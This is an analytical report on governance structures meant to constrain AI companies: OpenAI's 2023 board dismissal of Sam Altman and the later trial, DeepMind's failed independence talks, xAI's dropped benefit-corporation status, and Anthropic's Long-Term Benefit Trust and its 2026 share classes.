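*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) describes testimony in which Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the dismissal. She spoke of a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. One example, Daily Journal reports, was that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. McCauley recalled "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She had joined in 2018 believing that the structure could resist pressure from investors. But the structure needed management to keep the board informed, because the board could hardly judge whether the company was being careful if it could not rely on what the chief executive said.

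Murati complained that Altman said one thing to one person and the opposite to another, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest. He also testified that the board had given him little explanation beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming, Quartz (2026) reports.

Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The three independent directors had asked for supporting evidence, and he sent the memo only to them, using a form of disappearing email. He feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them. A serious weakness of the memo was that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her accounts with the other people she described. For example, the memo discussed an internal safety review of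 GPT-4 Turbo, but under questioning he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had been for or against it. He called the process leading to the dismissal "rushed" and the board "inexperienced".

All of these witnesses had something at stake. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, Altman was defending his job, and Sutskever and Murati had founded competing companies. Sutskever still owned part of OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. Much of what he knew came from Murati, so his memo and her testimony are not independent evidence. The evidence that the directors did not know about the ChatGPT launch is stronger, because they could report this firsthand.

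### What the jury decided

Musk accused OpenAI and its leaders of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves unjustly. He wanted up to $150 billion returned to the nonprofit, the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. The jurors found that he had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and missed a three-year deadline, as Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026) reported. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

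The jury decided nothing else. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jury did not reach the question of whether Microsoft had helped in any breach, or OpenAI's defense that Musk's own conduct barred his claims. It also made no finding on whether OpenAI had kept to its charitable purpose, whether Altman had been honest with the directors, or whether they had been wrong to dismiss him. The verdict therefore supports neither side on any of these points.

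### Why the dismissal failed

The founders may have sincerely meant the structure to constrain the company but made it too weak. Four board members removed Altman without consulting any investors, and founders who wanted a board only for show would have had little reason to give it that power. On this view, the founders had prepared for a conflict with shareholders but not for one with employees and a supplier.

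OpenAI's leaders may also have valued the board's power because it reassured people, and lost interest in it once the board used it. Altman and Brockman had helped build the structure, but neither accepted Altman's dismissal. McCauley testified that she had heard second-hand that they were phoning employees about an "evil coup". A founder who sincerely wants to be removable can still argue that a particular removal is a mistake, but he should then want the board to keep its power. Within a year, OpenAI was planning to end the nonprofit's control. Staff and Microsoft also resisted the dismissal, but they had not adopted the constraint, so their conduct is little evidence of why the founders did.

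A third explanation is that the directors had a defensible power and used it badly. The strongest support for this is what happened with Murati, who was the main source of the evidence against Altman and the board's choice to succeed him. Within three days, the board had replaced her and she had signed the letter against it. If she and Sutskever had told the staff why the directors no longer trusted Altman, some employees might have hesitated. Nadella could not get a clear explanation and called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. Fear of Altman's interference justified secrecy before the vote, but not saying so little afterwards.

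OpenAI's weak governance structure and the board's poor handling of the dismissal probably both contributed to its failure. The directors' mistakes help to explain why so many employees turned against them so quickly. The board could not recover from those mistakes because of the structure. Many boards have botched a dismissal, but their employees can rarely threaten to move together to the company's largest investor. With only one attempt to study, nobody can tell whether a well-prepared board would have succeeded in removing Altman.

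### Whether the attempt defeated its own purpose

Fried and Reiter see the dismissal as a case of "double trouble", as at Ben & Jerry's, because the directors nearly wiped out the investors and, in trying to make OpenAI safer, may have made it less safe. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and Murati and Sutskever, whom Fried and Reiter count among the more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to found rivals. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried said that the directors "achieved the exact opposite of their mission, as they saw it", but did not say that they had been wrong to act. Campbell's testimony gives this view some support. She worried that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience of safety, and OpenAI later dissolved both her team and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human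 control.

The best reply to Fried and Reiter is that these losses might have happened anyway. Campbell also described a gradual shift from research to products during her years at the company, and Sutskever testified that he left because he had a new vision that suited a new company. Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI after the dismissal with OpenAI before it, but they should compare it with what OpenAI would have become under a board that knew it was poorly informed and did nothing. That board would have kept its seats, but the seats might not have been worth much. The directors did put investors at risk, but within three months buyers were paying far more for OpenAI's shares than they had a year earlier.

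Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors would also have had little reason to dismiss a chief executive who was making the investors rich.

### The dismissal on the four tests

The board's power over OpenAI first visibly constrained the company on 17 November 2023, when four directors dismissed Sam Altman. The dismissal could have been very expensive, but mostly for employees and investors, because the four directors had little or no equity. The rest of the company refused to accept that risk, but three of the four directors accepted it until the staff revolted, which is good evidence that they took the mission seriously.

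The constraint loosened within five days, when the board reversed its decision. Toner attributed the reversal to Microsoft's offer rather than to anything new about Altman, so the board was responding to pressure. It kept its legal power, but most of the directors who had been willing to use that power left.

The formal right to amend OpenAI's constraints differed greatly from the practical power to change them. An outsider who read only the legal documents would have given management almost no chance of escaping the board's decision. A better estimate would have considered who could leave together, who would hire them and who supplied the computing power.

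OpenAI's publicity does fairly well on the marketing test. In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg interviewer that the board could fire him and that this was important. This was legally correct, and OpenAI was just as frank in its notice to investors. But the statement misled anyone who took it to mean that a dismissal would last. Altman knew of at least one practical limit. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter cites a Bloomberg article from the same month in which he said that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Since he said this publicly, and probably nobody at OpenAI foresaw the staff revolt, this looks more like an oversight than a deception.

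The episode is weaker evidence about the founders' motives than the removal of the profit cap. Founders who had wanted only to reassure others would very likely have fought the dismissal, but so would many sincere founders who thought the board had made a terrible mistake. The resistance is perhaps one and a half times as probable if the board's power was mainly a signal as it is if the founders sincerely meant to bind themselves. This ratio should not simply be multiplied by the ratio for the later attempt to end the nonprofit's control, because the outcome in November 2023 had already removed most of the directors who might have opposed that attempt.

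## Constraints that owners could remove at DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss their chief executive but could not stop the staff from threatening to follow him to Microsoft. Constraints at DeepMind and xAI had a simpler weakness, in that a single owner could refuse or remove them. Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and the laboratory's founders then spent years asking for a legal structure that would limit Google's control. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, registered as a benefit corporation in 2023 and gave up that status about a year later.

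### What DeepMind's founders got in 2014

Founders usually have the most bargaining power just before they sell. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms of its sale to Google, according to *DeepMind and Google*, and the two sides agreed that DeepMind would operate as a separate entity. Google also reportedly agreed to an ethics and safety board. Mustafa Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press for one, according to a *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's book about Hassabis.

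If the founders accepted a lower price in exchange for the board, that would be good evidence that they wanted it. But a buyer eager to employ DeepMind's researchers might have agreed to a board without asking for a lower price. The sale price doesn't show which happened, because accounts of it differ ($600 million in *DeepMind and Google*, $400 million according to Sifted) and nobody knows what Google would have paid without the board.

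Google has not published the agreement or a list of the board's members. There is no known case in which the board stopped Google from doing something, which matters more than whether it met, and outsiders cannot tell whether it had the power to. An ethics board that is a separate legal entity can hold a company to a contract, while a committee inside the company can usually only advise. Google has tended to prefer advisory bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council, for example, advises on whether DeepMind should go ahead with a model. In 2019 Google announced a council of outside advisers on AI, then closed it a week later after protests about two of the members.

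### The talks that ended in 2021

The founders evidently did not think the 2014 terms were enough, because they kept negotiating. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) reports that they considered several arrangements, including a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They argued for the nonprofit structure because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal revealed the talks in May 2021, a few weeks after Google ended them. DeepMind did not get its independence, and an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review its work.

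Google had a reason to refuse DeepMind more independence. It was paying for DeepMind's large losses and wanted products in return, according to *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*. An independent DeepMind could have kept its best research from Google.

Even if Google had agreed, DeepMind would still have needed outside funding and computing power. A nonprofit DeepMind that depended on Google for funding would have been about as exposed to Google as OpenAI's board was to Microsoft, unless Google had also promised years of funding that it could not withdraw.

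The founders had in practice much of the independence they could not get in writing. Sifted describes DeepMind as largely independent until April 2023, when Google announced that it would merge the laboratory with its other main AI group, Google Brain, less than five months after ChatGPT came out. Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime", and said that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. DeepMind's informal independence lasted about nine years and ended when Google badly needed the researchers for its own products.

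The protection of having a founder in charge has also weakened. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis became chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in August 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

Google does not object to public-benefit companies as such. The same announcement said that Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, was leaving to start Discovery Loop, an independent PBC, and that Google would invest in it and supply its computing. Google loses little if a company it doesn't own has to consider the public interest, but at DeepMind it would have been giving up control of a laboratory it already owned.

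### What a private effort can prove

DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a constraint in secret, which is unusually good evidence that they wanted more than to look trustworthy. They had little to gain from customers or legislators, who did not know about the talks, and they risked annoying the company that paid for their research.

However, at least some DeepMind employees presumably knew about the talks while they were under way, since the company told its staff when they ended. A laboratory that competes for researchers who worry about the misuse of AI can gain from telling them that independence is coming, for as long as the talks continue. This makes signaling less implausible, though the talks would be a lot of effort to reassure employees who would eventually see them fail.

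A more serious rival explanation is that the founders wanted to run their own laboratory. Independence would have protected their research from Google's product managers whether or not it made AI any safer. Of the two arrangements Singh mentions, a partial spinout could have given the founders more control and perhaps a valuable new stake in the company, whereas a nonprofit structure would have given them no prospect of such a stake. Their proposal of a nonprofit is therefore some evidence that they wanted to constrain the company. But it also fits the rival explanation, because founders who sat on a nonprofit's board might have answered to almost no one.

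Years of private negotiation are perhaps three or four times as likely if the founders sincerely wanted a constraint as if they wanted only publicity. The negotiations are much weaker evidence that the founders wanted a constraint rather than autonomy, because that ratio is much closer to 1. The founders' draft documents might settle the question, since they would show who was to control the new entity and whether anyone could overrule the founders.

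The constraint would mostly have bound Google. Like the directors of Ben & Jerry's, DeepMind's founders were trying to limit what a buyer could do with their company. But the Ben & Jerry's directors settled their terms before they sold, while DeepMind's founders apparently left the most important questions until after Google owned the company. By then their only leverage was their goodwill and the threat of resigning, so Google could put off an agreement.

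In July 2026, according to *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body within the United States government, modeled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers, to govern companies that build the most advanced models. Google could not dissolve such a body, but the proposal is weaker evidence of his motives than the earlier talks, because he made it in public and it would also bind Google's rivals.

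### What xAI promised as a benefit corporation

xAI registered in Nevada as a for-profit benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC, in 2023. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", with no mention of AI or safety, and it would have suited a bakery equally well. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* adds that Nevada law required a yearly outside assessment of how well xAI was living up to its purpose, and a public report. Around the same time, xAI disclosed plans to raise at least $1 billion.

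The annual report was the only definite duty. The directors also had to take the public into account, but almost any decision is compatible with having done that. According to *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups benefiting humanity*, only a director or a large shareholder could sue the company for neglecting its purpose. Grok's users and the rest of the society that xAI had promised to benefit could not. Musk controlled the company, so anyone able to sue was likely to be his colleague or a major investor in his business.

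Fried and Reiter explain that Delaware's law, which governs OpenAI and Anthropic, is also easy to satisfy. A court will accept a decision about how to balance profit and public benefit if the directors were informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. While the company is unlisted, only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent can sue. At Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026, that stake was worth $7.6 billion. Directors without a conflict of interest will usually owe no damages even if they lose. Fried and Reiter found no court decisions that explain how directors should balance profit and public benefit.

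### How xAI's status ended

xAI ended its benefit status in May 2024 without announcing it. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* summarizes the CNBC report that made this public the following year. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had found the change in the state's corporate records and accused xAI of using the status for publicity before abandoning it.

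During those months Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. The order of events is awkward for him:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | xAI registers as a benefit corporation in Nevada |
| Early 2024 | Musk sues OpenAI and its leaders |
| May 2024 | xAI ends its benefit status |
| June 2024 | Musk drops the suit |
| August 2024 | Musk files a similar suit |
| May 2025 | Musk's lawyer describes xAI as a PBC in a court filing against OpenAI |
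| Later in 2025 | CNBC reports that the status ended a year earlier |

The lawyer seems not to have known. Journalists made the same mistake. Fortune (2025), for example, listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be PBCs. For about a year, xAI kept much of the reputation of a PBC without having any of the duties.

The timing weakens the use of xAI in the lawsuit as an example of a better-behaved company. None of this affects whether Musk was right about OpenAI, which had taken charitable donations, some of them from him. xAI's promise was smaller, because the company had investors from the start and no donor had relied on its benefit status.

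xAI later merged with Musk's social network, X, and then became part of his rocket company, SpaceX. WIRED reported in 2026 that SpaceX's private valuation had risen above $1 trillion after it bought xAI, and that the company was preparing the prospectus for a public offering. Several AI safety groups, including the one that had found the Nevada records, signed a letter arguing that xAI's poor record on safety could complicate how investors saw the combined company. If xAI adopted a public-benefit purpose again, SpaceX could remove it, as the owner of all its shares.

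### The two cases on the four tests

Google bore the most visible cost at DeepMind, covering the laboratory's losses for years while letting it follow its own research interests. But Google may have thought this was the best way to run a research laboratory, so it was not clearly making a sacrifice for an ethical commitment. xAI gave up almost nothing. Its benefit status is not known to have prevented any decision, and in the earlier model its chance of escape was close to 1. It is doubtful that xAI even did the work of a yearly report, since it never published one. The failure was small, because xAI would have owed only one or two reports in little more than a year, but reporting was also the one thing a company with good intentions could easily have done.

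DeepMind's formal independence never began, so Google could loosen only its informal practice of letting DeepMind operate independently. Google ended that practice in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made it a competitive disadvantage, as the signaling explanation predicts for a constraint that an owner tolerates while it does little harm to the business. But Google had openly refused in 2021 to make DeepMind's independence permanent, so it can hardly be accused of pretending otherwise in 2023. The ethics board is more troubling, because it was supposed to check Google but, at least in the 2021 plan, consisted mostly of Google executives.

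xAI's decision is harder to interpret than it looks. A sincere company should have kept a status that cost so little, or replaced it with something stronger. But a company that wanted the status as a signal should have kept it too, for the same reason, especially in the middle of a lawsuit about broken missions. One answer is that xAI got rid of the duties quietly and kept the credit. Another is that nobody there cared much about the status, and that somebody dropped it to save paperwork or simplify a later deal. The lawyer's mistake fits this second explanation rather well. People who are carefully managing a signal usually tell their lawyers when they have stopped sending it.

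The company was therefore perhaps twice as likely to end the status quietly if it had adopted it as a signal as if it had been sincere, and even more likely to do so if it was indifferent. The original registration is almost no evidence of which kind of company it was, because all three kinds could easily have registered.

One side controlled amendments at both companies. Google could turn down any structure the founders proposed, and Musk controlled xAI, so he did not have to persuade anyone with an interest in keeping its status. No trustee or regulator stood in the way at either company, unlike at OpenAI, where two attorneys general did. Even a notice period would have helped at xAI, since a public warning in April 2024 would have kept journalists and a court from having wrong information for a year.

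The cases differ most in publicity. DeepMind's founders sought a constraint that would have reassured outsiders, but hardly mentioned it in public. xAI had a label that reassured people but constrained the company very little. An observer who counted only announced constraints would have given xAI credit in 2023 and DeepMind's founders none, although the founders had worked much harder for theirs. The observer would have misjudged motives but not protection, since neither company was under a limit that its owner could not remove. This report defines sincerity by whether a constraint was built to hold, and by that definition DeepMind's founders never bound anyone.

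Other companies may well have made failed attempts like DeepMind's. The public knows about DeepMind's only because people told a reporter, and a founder whose investors rejected a proposed trust at the first meeting would leave no record. Some companies without constraints may therefore have founders who badly wanted one.

### Founders who left OpenAI

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati had seen a board of mission guardians at work before they started their own companies, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Fried and Reiter list three firms with such guardians, and neither company is among them. This implies that neither founder copied the arrangement, although Fried and Reiter do not examine either company's charter.

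The omission of the two start-ups from the list does not show whether either has a public-benefit purpose, because a PBC without guardians would not qualify. xAI did not qualify even while it had benefit status. Private companies can also keep their most important terms secret. Delaware, for example, does not require a limited liability company to file its operating agreement, and Anthropic has not published the agreement that lists which board decisions need more than a simple majority. Either start-up could in principle have guardians without outsiders knowing. Secret guardians would be useless as a signal, so a founder would need some other reason to want them.

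If Sutskever and Murati did decide against guardians, their reasons are hard to guess. Sutskever could have concluded from Altman's return that guardians do not work, and so left them out while still caring a great deal about safety. Either founder may also have disliked having a board that could dismiss them. After November 2023, investors would probably have asked for a discount to accept such a board, so a founder who only wanted to look trustworthy also had less reason to create one.

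## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI before its board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, and they set up a body to guard their own company's mission. The documents for Anthropic's 2021 Series A funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. Anthropic and its lawyers looked for weaknesses in the plan until 2023, when Anthropic announced the result as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust remained in place when the company went public in November 2026, but the founders gained new powers at the same time.

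### How the trust works

The trust has places for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company's board chose the first five after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have chosen their own successors. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on renewals. Morley, Berger and Simmerman explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. All three helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, and Morley is also a law professor at Yale.

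The trust's power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or as the company raised more money, with the last increase due in November 2024. The board later grew to seven seats. The trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026).

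Class T also entitles the trust to advance warning of certain actions. From July 2024, for example, Anthropic had to give it five days' notice before selling or transferring stock that carried half of all votes. loops reports that by 2026, the actions requiring advance warning included handing over a sufficiently capable AI model. The trustees can ask the company for any information they reasonably need. The company may refuse in order to protect customers' confidential information, or if the request would cost far more than it was worth to the trust.

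The trustees have no say in daily management or strategy, as the company's 2026 share filing explicitly states (noted by Popular AI). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) credits the trust with the power to stop company decisions, but the trust can do this only through the directors it elects, who may disagree with the trustees. If the trustees thought a planned model was too dangerous, their strongest move would be to replace directors with others who would hold it back, but that could easily take longer than releasing the model.

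### Changing the trust before the public offering

In 2023 Anthropic disclosed that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent "if sufficiently large supermajorities" agreed, but it did not say how large. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the newsletter AI Lab Watch, objected that nobody could judge the trust without knowing the figures and who held the votes. In 2024 he obtained the company's certificate of incorporation, its basic legal charter, from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, published in AI Lab Watch, quotes the thresholds.

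Stockholders could approve a change to the trust's rights in two ways. Both became harder in November 2025, a year after the trust was due to gain the right to elect a majority of the board. In the table, preferred stock is the kind start-up investors usually buy, and Series A is the preferred stock from the 2021 funding round.

| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by class | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of Series A stock and of other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of Series A stock and 75% of other voting preferred stock |
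| One vote by everybody | 75% of all votes | 85% of all votes |

Non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares did not count. In a hypothetical example, the founders held 20 of every 100 votes, Series A investors 10, other preferred investors 50, and employees and other common stockholders 20. Before November 2025, the first route needed just over 10 votes from the founders, 5 from the Series A investors and 25 from the other preferred investors, or about 40 in total. After November 2025, it needed 15, 5 and 37.5 votes from the same groups, or 57.5 in total.

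The second route matters most if the founders want to keep the trust and everyone else wants to end it. In this example the other holders have 80 votes, enough to meet the 75 percent threshold but not the 85 percent one, so the higher threshold would have given the founders a veto. The founders could not have ended the trust alone at either date, and even with the employees' votes they would have had only 40.

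The founders would also have had to agree among themselves to use the first route. If the seven held equal amounts of stock, four of them could give their class's consent before November 2025, but six were needed afterwards. That assumption is realistic, because Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million shares in October 2026.

Amending the certificate required the approval of three quarters of the directors as well as a stockholder vote. On a board of five, this meant four directors, including at least two of the three whom the trust could elect. On a board of seven, it would mean six, including at least three of the trust's four. The requirement offered little protection until the trust had filled its seats.

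It also applied only to the certificate, not to the unpublished agreement that governs the trust. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that both documents used the same amendment procedures, which suggests that the thresholds in the table applied to the agreement too. But loops found that the certificate, as amended in September 2026, had no provision for stockholders to override the trust, and that Class T stock could become ordinary stock only with the trust's consent. loops concluded that any override provision must be in the trust agreement, so the most important terms were probably unpublished.

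The certificate confirmed part of Stein-Perlman's criticism. Anthropic had referred to "supermajorities", but until November 2025 the certificate required only bare majorities of three classes of stock for the stockholders' part of an amendment. He called Anthropic's description "odd and misleading" if it referred to the certificate, though he allowed that it might refer to the trust agreement. The certificate gave less support to his broader suspicion that the trust might have no real power. He found no major loophole, although he warned that he lacked the legal training to spot a well-hidden one, and he thought several provisions were consistent with a genuine attempt to give the trust some independence.

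He remained worried about a clause that lets the company and certain large, long-standing stockholders "enforce" the trust. The clause may be harmless, since every purpose trust needs someone to enforce its rules. The agreement's wording determines whether these stockholders can do more than that.

### The share classes of 2026

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, describes five classes of common stock. Three of them carry votes but no share of the profits.

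| Class | Who holds it | Voting rights | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other three directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
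| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |

Anthropic's leaders previously had no extra voting power, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*, and they owned little of the company by the standards of technology founders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, held about 2 percent, and each founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. Class F still keeps them in control, because its 50.1 percent does not depend on how many other shares they own or how many new ones the company issues.

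The founders must vote Class F together. If a majority of them cannot agree on how to vote it, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A. Class F disappears once the number of the seven founders still in the holding company has been below three for 90 days. Class T has no expiry date.

凤凰网 reports that one of the trust's four seats is "designated." When the trust fills this seat, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the question to an employee vote.

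The offering closed on 20 November and totaled 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Seven business partners privately bought another $26 billion of Class N stock. Amazon and Google, two of the largest outside shareholders, own 14.6 and 13.4 percent of the company but have no vote on general matters.

### Who can overrule the trust now

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can say no when the company's commercial interests conflict with its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who covers AI, reads the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

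The designated seat makes this claim plausible. The founders elect three of the seven directors, so they need one more vote for a majority. Suppose the director in the designated seat usually sides with them, and the trust wants to replace that person with someone tougher. If the nominating committee objects and the employees vote with the founders, the director stays and the founders keep their majority.

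The employees can only reject the trust's nominee and cannot install a candidate of their own. They also have no vote unless the committee objects first, and directors chosen by the trust may sit on that committee. However, Nasdaq does not require Anthropic to have an independent nominating committee, because one holder has most of the general votes, which makes it a "controlled company". If the designated seat is empty and the employees reject the trust's nominee, the rest of the board can split three to three. Under the September certificate the chief executive breaks ties, so the founders would probably win those votes as well. Mowshowitz is roughly right about control of the board, although the trust could still choose whomever it liked for its other three seats.

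If the 85 percent threshold for abolishing the trust carried over into the new structure and Class F counts toward it, the founders could end the trust with the support of about 70 percent of Class A votes (34.9 of the remaining 49.9 points). Public shareholders could not come close to the threshold without the founders. If Class F does not count, as Class T did not, the founders have only their Class A shares. A rough calculation from the holdings that Lichtenberg and Zinner report puts these at about 15 percent of the class, which would be just about enough to block the other shareholders.

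The offering therefore constrained outside investors more and the founders less. Before the offering, preferred investors had their own director, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The founders, if they agree, can now fill all three seats that the trust does not control. The trust kept its four seats, but the employee vote on one of them depends on a class of stock that Anthropic created for the offering.

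This is an improvement for anyone who mainly fears impatient shareholders, because the founders set up the trust and are best placed to protect it from them. But it makes the trust depend on the founders staying committed to the mission. At the offering price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, or about $4 billion after giving away 80 percent. The trustees were supposed to matter because they had no such financial stake.

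Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left. It would then elect four directors, and ordinary shareholders would elect three. But the founders' 50.1 percent would also be gone, which would probably make it easier for shareholders to abolish the trust if they wanted to.

None of these rules would prevent what happened to OpenAI's board in 2023, when staff and Microsoft used their practical power to undo its decision. Anthropic also depends heavily on its suppliers. Five of the seven partners that bought Class N stock in November already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through others. According to Zinner, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due within a year. Its suppliers' contracts cover terms such as when it can draw on their financing and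 what happens if it does not pay rent. Zinner notes that these contracts are not evidence that any supplier has used its rights to apply pressure. The proceeds of the offering, about $117 billion after fees, should make the company somewhat harder to pressure.

Class E formally gives the staff a little of the power that OpenAI's employees had only in practice. But if the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, employees could still threaten to follow him elsewhere, whatever the charter says about their votes.

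### Appointments and turnover

The trust was slow to use its powers. It was due to elect its first director in September 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of the technology executive Jay Kreps until May 2024. By then two of the five original trustees had left, including Paul Christiano, who later joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. The trust was also slow to replace them. By October 2026 the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, was the only original trustee left.

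The trust was due to gain the right to elect a board majority in November 2024, but its appointees did not form one until April 2026, going by how loops assigns the seats. That month the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, who joined Kreps, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell. The majority lasted little more than a month, ending when Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in late October.

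This left the board with three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Amodei, one of the directors chosen by stockholders, could break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. So for about five months before the offering, the founders held a stronger position than the trust's formal majority implied, though the trust could have changed this with a single appointment.

There may be a good reason for the delay. Many people who understand AI well enough to sit on Anthropic's board also work for, advise or invest in its rivals, and a company about to go public has to choose directors carefully. The vacancy is also better evidence about the trustees than about the founders, unless the founders had some influence over the trust's choices. loops mentions one possible source of influence, an unpublished voting agreement that the trust seems to have joined and that might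 require it to choose directors in certain ways.

Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, and its membership supports this description. The first trustees included Christiano, who had founded a research center on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. In October 2026 one place was vacant, and the four trustees were Shah, who runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The directors the trust has chosen are mostly experienced business executives. They probably know how to supervise a chief executive, but they may need management's help to judge whether a model is dangerous. OpenAI's directors found in 2023 how hard oversight is when the board doubts what management tells it.

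There is no known case of the trust removing a director, of its directors outvoting the founders, or of Anthropic changing a decision because the trustees objected. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) gives the trust a consulting role, but because the advice is private, the public has little way to tell whether it is excellent or whether the trust gives any at all.

### The investor override

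Fried and Reiter consider Anthropic a better model than OpenAI because, as Fortune (2026) summarizes their argument, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can terminate the trust, a power Fortune calls a kill switch. Trustees who know that investors can dismiss them have a reason to avoid the kind of fight that Ben & Jerry's directors started with Unilever. But they may also avoid fights that the mission requires, and Fried and Reiter do not think that Anthropic has solved this problem.

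Morley and colleagues had already defended the override in 2023. They argued that an arrangement this new had to be correctable, and described the stockholders' power as a failsafe against the trustees' actions. The majority required to use it would grow as the company gained experience and its technology became more powerful. The need for correction is a good reason to make the trust amendable, but it does not explain why investors should hold the power to amend it, since the trust was supposed to resist their pressure. A court or an independent panel could have held the power instead. Morley and colleagues also write that the override safeguards stockholders' interests, which suggests that it was partly a concession to investors.

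Both the benefit and the drawback that Fried and Reiter describe depend on the trustees believing investors might use the override. If an 85 percent vote is practically impossible, the threat of one will neither restrain reckless trustees nor frighten cautious ones. If the threat is credible enough to discipline the trustees, it is also credible enough to weaken the trust.

Anthropic's founders might well support the trustees in a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's, where the guardians opposed a profit-seeking owner. Investors would then have great difficulty using the override, even if the trustees were behaving foolishly. In a conflict like the one at OpenAI, where the chief executive and the investors both opposed the board, the founders and a large majority of shareholders could vote together to end the trust, and would not need to threaten a walkout. Since the offering, the override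 has therefore protected investors mainly when they agree with the founders.

Fried and Reiter's case for the override is strongest if trustees are more likely to do too much than too little. The trust's record so far suggests they are more likely to do too little. Over three years, it let vacancies last for months and is not known to have opposed management on anything. But a good board would also not have opposed management if the company had done nothing the trustees objected to.

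### The announcement and the prospectus

Anthropic's 2023 announcement was fairly modest. The company called the trust an experiment it was not yet ready to recommend to others, predicted that the trust would not interfere in ordinary commercial decisions, and disclosed the stockholders' override. The announcement's main failing was the word "supermajorities", which made the override sound harder to use than it is by one of the routes in the certificate. To find this out, a reader would have had to order the certificate from Delaware.

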